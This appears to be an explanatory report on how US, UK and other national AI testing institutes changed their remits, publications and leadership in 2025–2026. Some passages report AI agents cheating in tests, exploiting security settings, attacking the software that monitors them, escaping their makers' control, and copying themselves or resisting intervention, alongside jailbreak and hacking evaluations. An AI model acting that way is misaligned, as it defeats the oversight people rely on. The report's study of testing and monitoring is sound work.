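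The Associated Press reports that the institute has lost staff. When hiring is halted, the research that continues depends partly on who happens to leave. If the only specialist in a subject leaves and the institute cannot hire another, work on that subject may end. The officials who halted hiring might not know that they had changed the research.

These are the likely effects of lacking a director and money. No public record shows that either problem ended a particular project, and some work continued. Under Raman, for example, the institute issued the October guidance on incidents during AI training and evaluation.

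It is also unclear whether anyone intended these effects. The Commerce Department said it was looking for a director, and Trump's science adviser asked Congress for more resources. The government may have failed to find someone willing to take the job. Burns's removal probably made the search harder, because many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A candidate from one of those companies now has to consider what happens if the White House falls out with that company.

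## What happened to the US institute's research and publications?

The US institute has published no report devoted to an American AI model since December 2024, as far as NIST's website shows, but it published five on Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. It also wrote more guidance on testing methods and on the security of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing model assessments. It published two more in July and apparently none between then and 1 December, though it continued to publish general guidance.

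### Outputs by subject

NIST's list of the institute's announcements is undated and has gaps. For example, it omits an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking and the withdrawn announcement of the May 2026 testing agreements. The table fills the gaps from other NIST pages and press reports. Some reports appear in more than one row because they cover several subjects.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 1 December | Change |
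|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and synthetic content | Part of NIST's generative AI guidance | Nothing listed | Nothing listed | Absent from the list after 2024 |
| Chemical and biological risk | Part of draft guidance for developers | Part of a second draft | Biology questions in the GLM-5.2 tests | No clear trend |
| Cyber risk | Part of draft guidance for developers | Cyber tasks in the DeepSeek tests | Report on Kimi K3's hacking ability | Grew |
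| Security of AI agents | Nothing listed | Posts on agents and on cheating in agent tests | Request for information; standards initiative; incident practices | Grew |
| American models | Joint reports with the UK institute on an upgraded Claude and on OpenAI's o1 | Comparison models only | Comparison models only | Separate reports ended |
| Chinese models | Nothing listed | DeepSeek; Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2; Kimi K3 | New, then grew |
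| General methods | Draft guidance for developers | Second draft; post on measurement science | Drafts on benchmarks and uplift; reports on statistics and monitoring | Grew |

The clearest loss is in the public reports on American models. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude and then o1 before their release, and published both sets of results (the o1 report on 18 December 2024, according to UK AISI). The US institute went on testing American models, but it has since published those results mainly as a baseline for comparison with Chinese models.

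Transformer noted in July 2026 that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American one. The US institute may have found nothing that the British had missed, or it may have reported its findings privately. It also has less than a third of the British institute's staff.

Nobody has reported an order to end the public reports on American models. The last one appeared a month before Trump returned to office and about 18 months before the halt of June 2026, so the halt cannot be why they ended. Almost two years have passed without another, while the companies released many new models. That looks more like a policy, possibly an unwritten one, than a gap of a few months under a new president would, though two reports are too few to establish a trend.

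The table shows little about what happened to work on bias and synthetic content. The institute had never had much on either subject under its own name, and much of the work on labelling AI-generated images belonged to the consortium, whose agreement dropped it in March 2025. The empty cells are consistent with the change to the agreement's wording, but they would look much the same if the work had stayed elsewhere in NIST.

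The institute's growing work on general methods is the best evidence that its science survived. A draft on automated benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) was open for comment until 31 March 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives its aims as valid, transparent and reproducible tests. Another report covers ways to monitor AI systems after companies deploy them. On NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, staff describe using AI tools to search the transcripts of agent tests for cheating, such as a model looking up an answer it was supposed to work out.

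A February 2026 report on statistics shows how technical this work is. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains that the report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the expected score on the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. But if those questions are a random sample, its generalized accuracy could easily be eight points higher or lower, and a rival that scores 84% may be no better. The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, which can separate a system's ability from the difficulty of particular questions. These statistical models measure the uncertainty more precisely if the evaluator specifies them correctly.

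None of this work is partisan, and the institute could have done it under either of its earlier names. It also lets outsiders check ministers' claims that one country's models have beaten another's.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

The institute published its first report on Chinese models on 30 September 2025, about ten weeks after the government directed it to study them in the AI Action Plan. It tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. According to GovCon Exec, the institute compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, in fields including software engineering and cybersecurity. The American models did better on almost every measure. The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

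The institute also compared cost, security and adoption, and found DeepSeek behind on all three. In its release, NIST presented DeepSeek's security weaknesses and the censorship of its answers as possible risks.

Security and censorship need different kinds of tests. If testers ask a model to break into a practice computer, a program can check whether it got in. To test for Chinese state narratives, testers have to decide which claims count as state narratives, write questions that might draw them out, and judge whether an answer repeats a claim, disputes it or avoids the subject. A refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings is censorship, but it differs from a false account of them. Testers also need to put the same questions to models from other countries, because a model can get history wrong for reasons other than government influence.

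As with ideological bias, testers find only the slant they look for. Testers who use a list of Chinese Communist Party claims cannot tell whether an American model repeats claims that suit the US government.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew much broader conclusions from the results. He called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and said that "American AI dominates" and that the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk reported that the administration had ordered the comparison.

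A critic can fairly object to both the choice of what to test and the framing of the results. The White House picked the country, and a cabinet member whose job includes selling American technology announced the results. Tests of three models from one Chinese company cannot show that *foreign* AI is dangerous, since the institute did not test French or Canadian models, which are also foreign. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-5, which is a long time in this field. The institute also tested the newer V3.1, which partly answers this last objection.

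The defence is that a political reason for running a test does not make the result wrong. The Federal Trade Commission had its own reasons for requesting a test of AD-X2, a battery additive, in 1950, but the additive still did nothing. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. A sceptical laboratory can therefore download them and repeat the tests, which it could not do with an unreleased OpenAI model.

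The interest in China was bipartisan. In May 2025, before Lutnick renamed the institute, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) urged him to expand its work on Chinese AI, calling the launch of DeepSeek's R1 a wake-up call. An institute under a Democratic president would probably have tested DeepSeek too, though perhaps without the line about domination.

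On balance, the objections weaken Lutnick's statement much more than they weaken the measurements. American models did lead on those benchmarks, and a business choosing a model could use the security findings whatever it thought of him. The remaining objection concerns the reports as a series. If the institute publishes full reports only on Chinese models, readers learn about Chinese weaknesses in detail and American ones in passing, so the public gets a lopsided picture even if every report is accurate.

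### A narrowing gap

The later reports fit Lutnick's message less well. The institute tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes it as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In a report of 1 May 2026, the institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had become the most capable Chinese model and was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

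GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was closer still to American models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, and its hacking ability equal to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The gap was therefore roughly six months overall and four months in hacking.

The institute gets these comparisons by combining many tasks into one score. An increase of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For example, a model with an even chance of solving a task would succeed about ten times in eleven if its score were 400 points higher.

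GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese models the institute had tested. The institute added that anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

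The American and British institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers two main tests:

- **ExploitBench** has 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
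- **The Last Ones** is a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

The testers pointed out that the simulated network had no active defenders and that Kimi K3's overall cyber score had a wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public would not get the same results from those models.

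The shrinking gap hardly shows America dominating, but it doesn't prove that nobody interfered, because it also had political uses. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight*, Kimi K3's release revived a push inside the administration to restrict Chinese models. Officials who wanted restrictions could quote a report that China was catching up, while those who wanted to boast could quote one that it was far behind. The caveats are better evidence of independence because they are inconvenient for both groups.

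### The halt and the questions from Congress

In early June 2026, the institute was reportedly told to stop publishing. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, the halt applied while the administration implemented Trump's new testing order, and the institute kept evaluating models internally. The Journal did not name its sources, some of whom saw a contest over control of testing and said officials were annoyed that Trump's order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

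Security may also have been a reason. The testing order classifies the government's new cyber benchmark, and a public report on which models are best at hacking could help attackers choose one. But six weeks later the institute reported publicly that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent attempts at cyberattacks, which weakens this explanation. Officials may think it acceptable to publish this about a Chinese model but not about an American one. That policy is defensible on security grounds, though it would also make the published record more lopsided.

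On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the two White House officials with the most say over the institute. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in testing but asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He appealed to the administration's own aims, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that the reports on DeepSeek's security flaws help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

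Three weeks later, on 17 July, the institute released its assessment of GLM-5.2, which it had finished on 8 July. The Kimi K3 report followed on 23 July. Nobody has publicly explained these releases. Budd's letter may have helped, but officials could also have lifted the halt for their own reasons, exempted Chinese models, or begun approving reports one at a time.

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify blocking the assessment reports, removing the company agreements from the website and, as he put it, ousting two directors (Khanna, 2026). He also asked how the department would address the risks of Kimi K3 and measure those of future Chinese models without a permanent director.

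His most specific complaint was that the institute no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment supports him, since its key findings cover ability, hacking, biology and jailbreaks but not political content. The Kimi K3 report covers only cyber, but the institutes said Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run. Khanna asked whether the institute would test future Chinese models for Communist Party talking points at all. If it has stopped, it has dropped a task the Action Plan explicitly gave it, though critics who called that task political would have little reason to object.

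Khanna wanted answers by 1 September. No public reply from the Commerce Department has come to light, though it may have answered him privately.

### What the institute still publishes

In November the Associated Press said that the institute had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), also states that the institute "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. It dates Congress's questions to August, although Budd had raised the matter in June.

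These are the relevant publications from NIST after the reported halt:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Source within NIST | Names a tested model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | The institute | Yes |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 | The institute, with its British counterpart | Yes |
| 16 October | Practices for incidents in AI training and evaluation | The institute, with the NSA and CISA | No |
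| 2 November | Report of a workshop on AI incidents | NIST's cybersecurity programme | No |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | The institute | No |

The Associated Press seems to be right that the institute has published no reports on named models since July. But a four-month gap is not unusual for the institute. About five months passed between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, when nobody had told it to stop. It is a little more suspicious that no full report has followed the "preliminary" one on Kimi K3.

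The October practices advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security settings, and to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the software that monitors it. After an incident, developers should check that their strengthened controls would have caught it, for example by replaying what the agent did. According to National Law Review, the practices also warn that a developer who corrects a model carelessly could reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident, or make it harder to detect next time.

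The practices address the loss of human control over AI, a risk that Lutnick left out of the institute's mission in June 2025. The institute has returned to the subject, although no one has restored the word "safety". According to ExecutiveGov, the practices draw on the institute's experience running secure tests of frontier models, and members of a consortium task group on agent containment commented on them.

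NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) came from another part of the agency, so it provides little information about the institute. It reports on a May workshop attended by more than 400 people, and its next steps include updating NIST's general guidelines on cyber incidents.

The institute's newest publication is the November draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system. Researchers usually measure it by giving the same task to one group with the system and another without it. If 10 of 50 people succeed without help and 25 of 50 succeed with it, the uplift is 30 percentage points. Testers need a comparison like this to find out whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon, because a model can answer biology exam questions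 without being much use in a laboratory.

Guidance of this kind cannot replace the missing reports. A company can use it to learn how to measure whether its model helps amateurs, but customers, journalists and members of Congress also need the results of independent tests of particular models.

### Why the output cannot prove the cause

The work on Chinese models is the strongest evidence of political influence. The White House ordered it in July 2025, the first report appeared in September, and Lutnick credited the Action Plan. But the order was not the only cause, because members of both parties had also asked for the work and DeepSeek had become a serious competitor.

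The work on agents has at least two explanations. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented the October practices as progress on the Action Plan's incident response task. But companies were also releasing more agents, and the Associated Press describes mounting reports of agents that had escaped their makers' control, so a testing institute would have needed to address them under any president.

Access to models also affects what the institute publishes. It can download an open-weight Chinese model and publish its findings without permission. It has to be more careful with unreleased American models, because a company that expects an embarrassing public report might stop sharing them. The companies also help choose the research. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company contributing expertise to the institute's testing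 methods under their new agreement.

Access cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute publish reports on their models in 2024, and they still describe the British institute's findings in their own documents. OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight, like DeepSeek's models, so the institute could have published a full report on it just as freely, but it used gpt-oss only for comparison.

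The institute's small staff also limits how many full public reports it can write. Staff who expect their superiors to block public reports may stop drafting them, and outsiders could not distinguish this from a lack of time.

All these explanations concern what the institute published, which may differ a good deal from what it studied. Congress could ask for a list of completed evaluations, with dates and a note of which ones officials had withheld. This would settle much of the argument without disclosing any classified result. In their letters, Budd asked for publication in general and Khanna asked for reasons, but neither asked for such a list.

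## What changed when the UK institute swapped safety for security?

The UK institute dropped bias as a research subject and added crime in February 2025, but most of its other research continued. It still studies how AI systems might escape human control and how chatbots change people's opinions, and the government has given it more money. There was more upheaval at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, when the same minister pressed it five months later to turn to defence. Its staff complained to a regulator and its chief executive left.

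### The old remit and the new one

When the UK government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. DSIT then listed four areas for the first evaluations: misuse, societal impacts, the strength of AI systems' safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, and trust in institutions. DSIT added that both safety and security were in scope.

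Security usually means protection against people who intend harm, such as hackers. Safety also covers unintended harm, such as a medical chatbot giving women worse advice than men, or an AI agent copying itself to avoid being switched off. Removing "safety" from the institute's name could have meant dropping both problems, but Technology Secretary Peter Kyle dropped only bias and kept the risk of AI escaping human control.

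Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's statement that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) repeated the point ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. The table compares the founding remit with his speech, the statement and the letter.

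| Subject | Founding remit, November 2023 | Kyle's instructions, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | One of the societal impacts to evaluate | Dropped; left to other DSIT schemes |
| Disinformation and manipulation | Listed under both misuse and societal impacts | Neither kept nor dropped by name |
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Listed under misuse | The main focus |
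| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not among the listed priorities, though cybercrime was | New criminal misuse team |
| Loss of control | Deception, self-copying, resistance to human intervention | Still in scope |
| Origin of models | Open and closed systems; no mention of country | Test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" |

The criminal misuse team was to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry). One of the team's first subjects was AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The government had just announced plans to outlaw AI tools optimised for making such images, so the team's research could support a new law. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to assess scientific abilities useful for both medicine and weapons. Kyle also named the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security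 Research as partners.

The order to test models from anywhere came weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry. Kyle praised American companies for taking security seriously but, unlike the White House in July, he did not name a country to investigate. He said the results could not be discussed in public, though Britain would share them with its allies. But in 2023 DSIT had promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world". The British and American institutes still published their joint tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

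### How the work could stay the same and lose a subject

Kyle said in the February statement that the institute's work "won't change". Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* put that promise next to the one about bias, and the two conflict if taken literally. The government was also inconsistent about whether the emphasis on security was new. On 14 February it wrote that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of British AI policy from that day. Ten days later, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament, used the word "continue" instead.

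Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, supported the claim of continuity, saying "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security". The journalist Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, compared this with the record and found that the institute had explicitly studied whether AI could manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when used in transport and emergency services. It had also invited grant applications on these subjects. The AI Safety Institute had organised its early evaluations around three kinds of risk, including societal impacts.

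A UK government document from before the 2023 Bletchley summit partly supports Hogarth. It explained that the summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control because existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with bias and misinformation. But the document described the agenda for a two-day meeting, and the government put bias and misinformation into the institute's remit at almost the same time. Hogarth was therefore right about the institute's main emphasis, but wrong if he meant that social harms had never been part of its job.

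The two promises are fairly consistent if bias had been a small part of the institute's work. A chemist testing whether a model could help someone make nerve gas would have noticed no difference after Kyle's speech, but the work had plainly changed for anyone studying discrimination.

The promise not to focus on freedom of speech is stranger, because DSIT had not listed it among the institute's evaluation priorities. It makes more sense as a reply to people who regarded AI safety as a cover for censorship. US Vice President J. D. Vance had told the Paris AI summit that week that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and he attacked European governments over free speech at the Munich conference on the day of Kyle's announcement. Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Meyer concluded that Britain seemed to be aligning itself with Donald Trump.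 The timing supports his conclusion, but no minister has confirmed it.

Kyle's own reason, given in Munich, was that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, so they were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He has a point. A hiring model often cannot both select men and women at equal rates and make mistakes about them at equal rates, and which is fairer is not a scientific question. But testers could still report both figures and let ministers choose. The institute already has to make comparable judgements about danger, such as how much help with a virus is too much.

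In his letter, Kyle gave Onwurah a second reason, that other parts of DSIT were already dealing with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to bias and discrimination, and DSIT's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI responsibly. This answered Meyer's question about who would monitor bias from then on, which the government had left open when it made the announcement. The reason also fits the institute's founding paper, in which DSIT said the institute should focus on research that others could not or would not do.

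Neither scheme, as Kyle described it, tests new frontier models. The institute could test them because companies let it examine their models before release. Kyle made other teams responsible for bias without giving them this access, so the government probably became less able to detect discrimination by the most advanced models before their release.

### The critics

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from its AI institute's remit. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. The founding paper had named his organisation among those whose work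 the government's institute would build on when studying societal impacts.

His point about public opinion is awkward for Kyle, who justified the change partly as a way to increase confidence in AI. The foreign scandals are weaker evidence for keeping work on bias at this institute. The best-known Australian and Dutch cases involved government systems for recovering welfare debts and checking childcare benefits, which were much simpler than a frontier model. An institute that tests new models from OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have examined them, whatever its remit.

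Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, argued that if the government stopped asking what training data companies use, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. This was a specific loss, because DSIT's founding paper had suggested that the institute might develop techniques for finding bias in training data.

The AI Now Institute, an American group often critical of large technology companies, had a different complaint. Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, feared that frontier models for military use would be declared ready too early, after superficial testing. She partly welcomed the partnership with the defence laboratory, because such models could have serious weaknesses. For example, an enemy might be able to extract sensitive information from a model's training data. But she wanted independent evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships".

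The same press release contained an example of what Khlaaf warned about, an agreement with Anthropic to explore how Claude could improve public services. DSIT's Sovereign AI unit negotiated it, and the institute was not a party. But Kyle oversaw both the unit and the institute, so he was responsible for testing Anthropic's models while also wanting the company's help with economic growth. This conflict of interest would have existed under the old name too. Khlaaf's warning has held up better than most of that week's commentary, because the government has kept making deals with AI companies.

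Some reporters overestimated how much the institute was abandoning. Meyer wrote that it no longer seemed to be focusing on AI running out of control, and Computing also treated the wider risks of AI as excluded. But Kyle said in Munich that the institute wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". He then told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The press release did not mention loss of control, which probably explains the mistake.

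### What the institute studied afterwards

The research agenda the institute published in 2025 is closer to Kyle's letter than to the press release. It has programmes on cyberattacks, dangerous science and criminal misuse, as the new name suggests. It also has programmes on autonomous systems, AI's influence over people, and society's resilience to AI, as well as technical work on keeping AI systems under control. No programme is about bias.

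Loss of control has become more prominent since the renaming. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In November 2026 its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, mostly about the same problem. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

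The institute also continued its research on social effects. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), researchers from the institute and several universities had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about political issues and measured how far their opinions moved. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In December 2025 the institute reported that about a third of the people it had surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the previous year.

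The institute was still studying persuasion in June 2026, when it and the University of Oxford released *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, another study by Hackenburg and colleagues. They found that AI systems beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and were almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The institute studied whether chatbots can change voters' opinions with false claims. This is research on misinformation, so Kyle's change did not end that part of the founding remit. Persuasion is easy to defend as a security subject, because fraudsters and foreign governments would like to use it. But the institute also studied emotional reliance on chatbots, which usually involves no criminal or foreign enemy, so its staff evidently had some freedom to interpret the word "security".

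Bias had no such protection. Before the renaming, the institute had tested whether language models gave different career advice to people of different class and sex. It does not seem to have published anything comparable since, or to have produced the tool for analysing training data. No minister is publicly known to have cancelled a particular project, and the institute has not explained what became of its early bias tests, which may have finished. But a researcher who wanted to repeat them on a newer model would have had trouble getting approval because bias was outside the remit.

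The UK institute did lose part of its remit, but less than "dropping safety" suggests. The loss is easier to trace than the changes at the US institute because Kyle wrote to Parliament about what he was removing and who would deal with it instead.

### Ministers, money and the return of "safety"

Kyle left DSIT in September 2025, and Liz Kendall replaced him as technology secretary. Burnham's government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, though the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT at the end of November. No minister since Kyle has changed its remit as visibly. Its directors in November 2026 were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, as the AI Security Institute notes beside their letter. De Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, on AI in 2023 and was now advising a Labour government, which would be hard to imagine in Washington.

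The institute's funding has also grown. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that sum covers several years, the annual increase will be much smaller than £120 million.

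The rest of the autumn package includes £165 million for protection against biological threats and £10 million a year for understanding how AI will change jobs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The government still funds research on AI's social effects, but it spends much less on this than on security, which suggests that ministers now consider security more urgent.

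More money does not guarantee access to models. UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*, which summarises an interview in The Guardian, reports that leading AI companies had asked for their models to go to the US institute before the British one could test them. The article does not name the companies. If its second-hand account is accurate, US decisions could delay British tests.

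Burnham has brought the word "safety" back without changing the institute's name. In the statement that accompanied the directors' letter, 10 Downing Street promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham also gave the institute the job of publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and he offered its expertise to other countries. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

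This is also redirection, although researchers who disliked Kyle's change may like this one. Burnham asked for the letter's publication on the day he called for an international agreement, so the institute's warning helped him make his case, but that does not mean he influenced its contents. The directors said they were "highly uncertain" whether AI would outrun human control, and Burnham repeated this caveat when he quoted their conclusion to a parliamentary committee. A stronger sign of independence would be a published finding that embarrassed him, for example that a company he was courting had released a dangerous model.

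### The Alan Turing Institute and the turn to defence

The Alan Turing Institute differs from the AI Security Institute in its legal form as well as its work. It is a charity with its own trustees, founded by a group of universities in 2015, and it does research on subjects from health to weather forecasting. Ministers cannot simply give its staff instructions, but they can influence it through most of its core funding, which comes from the government. In 2024 the government awarded it £100 million over five years.

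In early July 2025 Kyle wrote to its chair, Doug Gurr, demanding that the institute make defence and national security the core of its work and build closer ties to the military and the intelligence agencies. He suggested that it needed executives with relevant experience, a fairly clear hint that the leadership should change. He also said the government would review the institute's long-term funding the following year. Current funding would continue while the institute carried out the reforms, which implied that the funding would be at risk if it refused.

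In December 2024, seven months before Kyle's letter, more than 90 of the institute's employees had signed a letter expressing no confidence in its leadership. Managers were already cutting jobs and closing projects, including work on online safety, housing and health inequality, in a reorganisation called Turing 2.0. Kyle's letter therefore cannot have started those cuts, though it gave managers another reason not to reverse them.

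In August a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They warned that the threat to funding could make the institute collapse, and they accused its board of failing in its legal duties and tolerating a toxic internal culture. The staff feared what Kyle might do with the funding, but they also agreed with him that the institute was badly run, so their complaint was not simply a protest against defence research.

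Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced in September 2025 that she would step down. Kyle had hinted at this change, although many of her staff had wanted it before he did.

By October 2026 George Williamson was running the institute, and his priorities were close to those in Kyle's letter. He made national resilience the institute's priority and told The Guardian that Britain should not depend on foreign AI that it can neither check nor control. His example was the American decision in June to restrict Anthropic's models, which had cut off users abroad. According to KultureGeek's *IA souveraine*, a French account of his plans, he prefers smaller, specialised models for defence, health care, essential infrastructure and British companies to copying the giant American ones. In October the institute advertised a permanent post for this work, paying £96,000 to £115,000, according to The Alan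 Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*.

Williamson has kept some civilian subjects. He mentioned weather forecasting, agriculture and the detection of disinformation, and he described climate problems as part of national security. The AI Security Institute's work on persuasion survived in a similar way. A researcher in Britain can apparently keep studying a social or environmental problem under the new priorities if someone can explain why it matters to national security, which is harder to do for health inequality and housing.

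The institute's position has improved, at least with its funders. On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" in giving taxpayers better value, after some critics had wanted to wind the institute down. That finding doesn't show whether a minister should choose the institute's research, because a well-run defence laboratory could get the same praise.

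### Why one body accepted the change and the other did not

The AI Security Institute's staff had less to lose than the Turing's. Most of them had joined to study dangerous capabilities or loss of control, and Kyle told them to continue that work. Turing staff working on health or the environment had good reason to think that a turn to defence would end their projects, and managers had already warned some of them that their jobs were at risk.

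Funding widened the difference. The government gave the AI Security Institute £240 million in the year it changed the institute's name, whereas Kyle warned the Turing about its future funding when he made his demands. Researchers may put up with a name they dislike if they can hire more colleagues.

The law also made it easier for the Turing's staff to complain, because they work for a charity and could ask an outside regulator to investigate its trustees. The AI Security Institute's staff are civil servants, who must carry out ministers' decisions and cannot freely criticise them in public, so the lack of public protest there is only weak evidence that they all agreed with Kyle. Some may have objected privately or left.

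The Turing's staff were already angry when Kyle wrote to Gurr. If they had trusted their leaders, they might have helped them resist the minister, as staff at the US National Bureau of Standards did in 1953 when they defended Allen Astin. Instead they fought the board, and Kyle did not have to negotiate with a united institute.

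## Have other countries and the international network moved the same way?

Other countries have mostly not moved the same way. Canada, Singapore and South Korea all had "safety" in the names of their AI institutes in 2026, and Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped the word. But the network that connects these bodies removed "safety" from its name in December 2025, and its members now describe its purpose as better measurement.

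### The national bodies

Many governments copied the British AI safety institute. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts seven later institutes, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. Australia announced its own a week after that count appeared. The European Union has an AI Office, which can test models but is also a regulator.

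There is little recent evidence about the Japanese and Indian institutes, so the table may miss a change there in 2026.

| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Main task | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | Research on the risks of advanced AI | Name kept; minister now stresses adoption |
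| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Government decision | Methods and guidance for evaluating AI safety | No known change |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), under the science ministry | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | Risk evaluation; research on prevention and policy | Gained a basis in law |
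| Singapore AI Safety Institute | A centre at Nanyang Technological University, with government funding | Government designation | Research on testing and safer AI | Name kept |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Government programme | Safety research through partner institutions | Announced in January 2025 |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | Testing new AI and advising regulators | Announced in November 2025 |
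| European AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision; EU AI Act | Supervising general-purpose models | Enforcement powers due from August 2026 |

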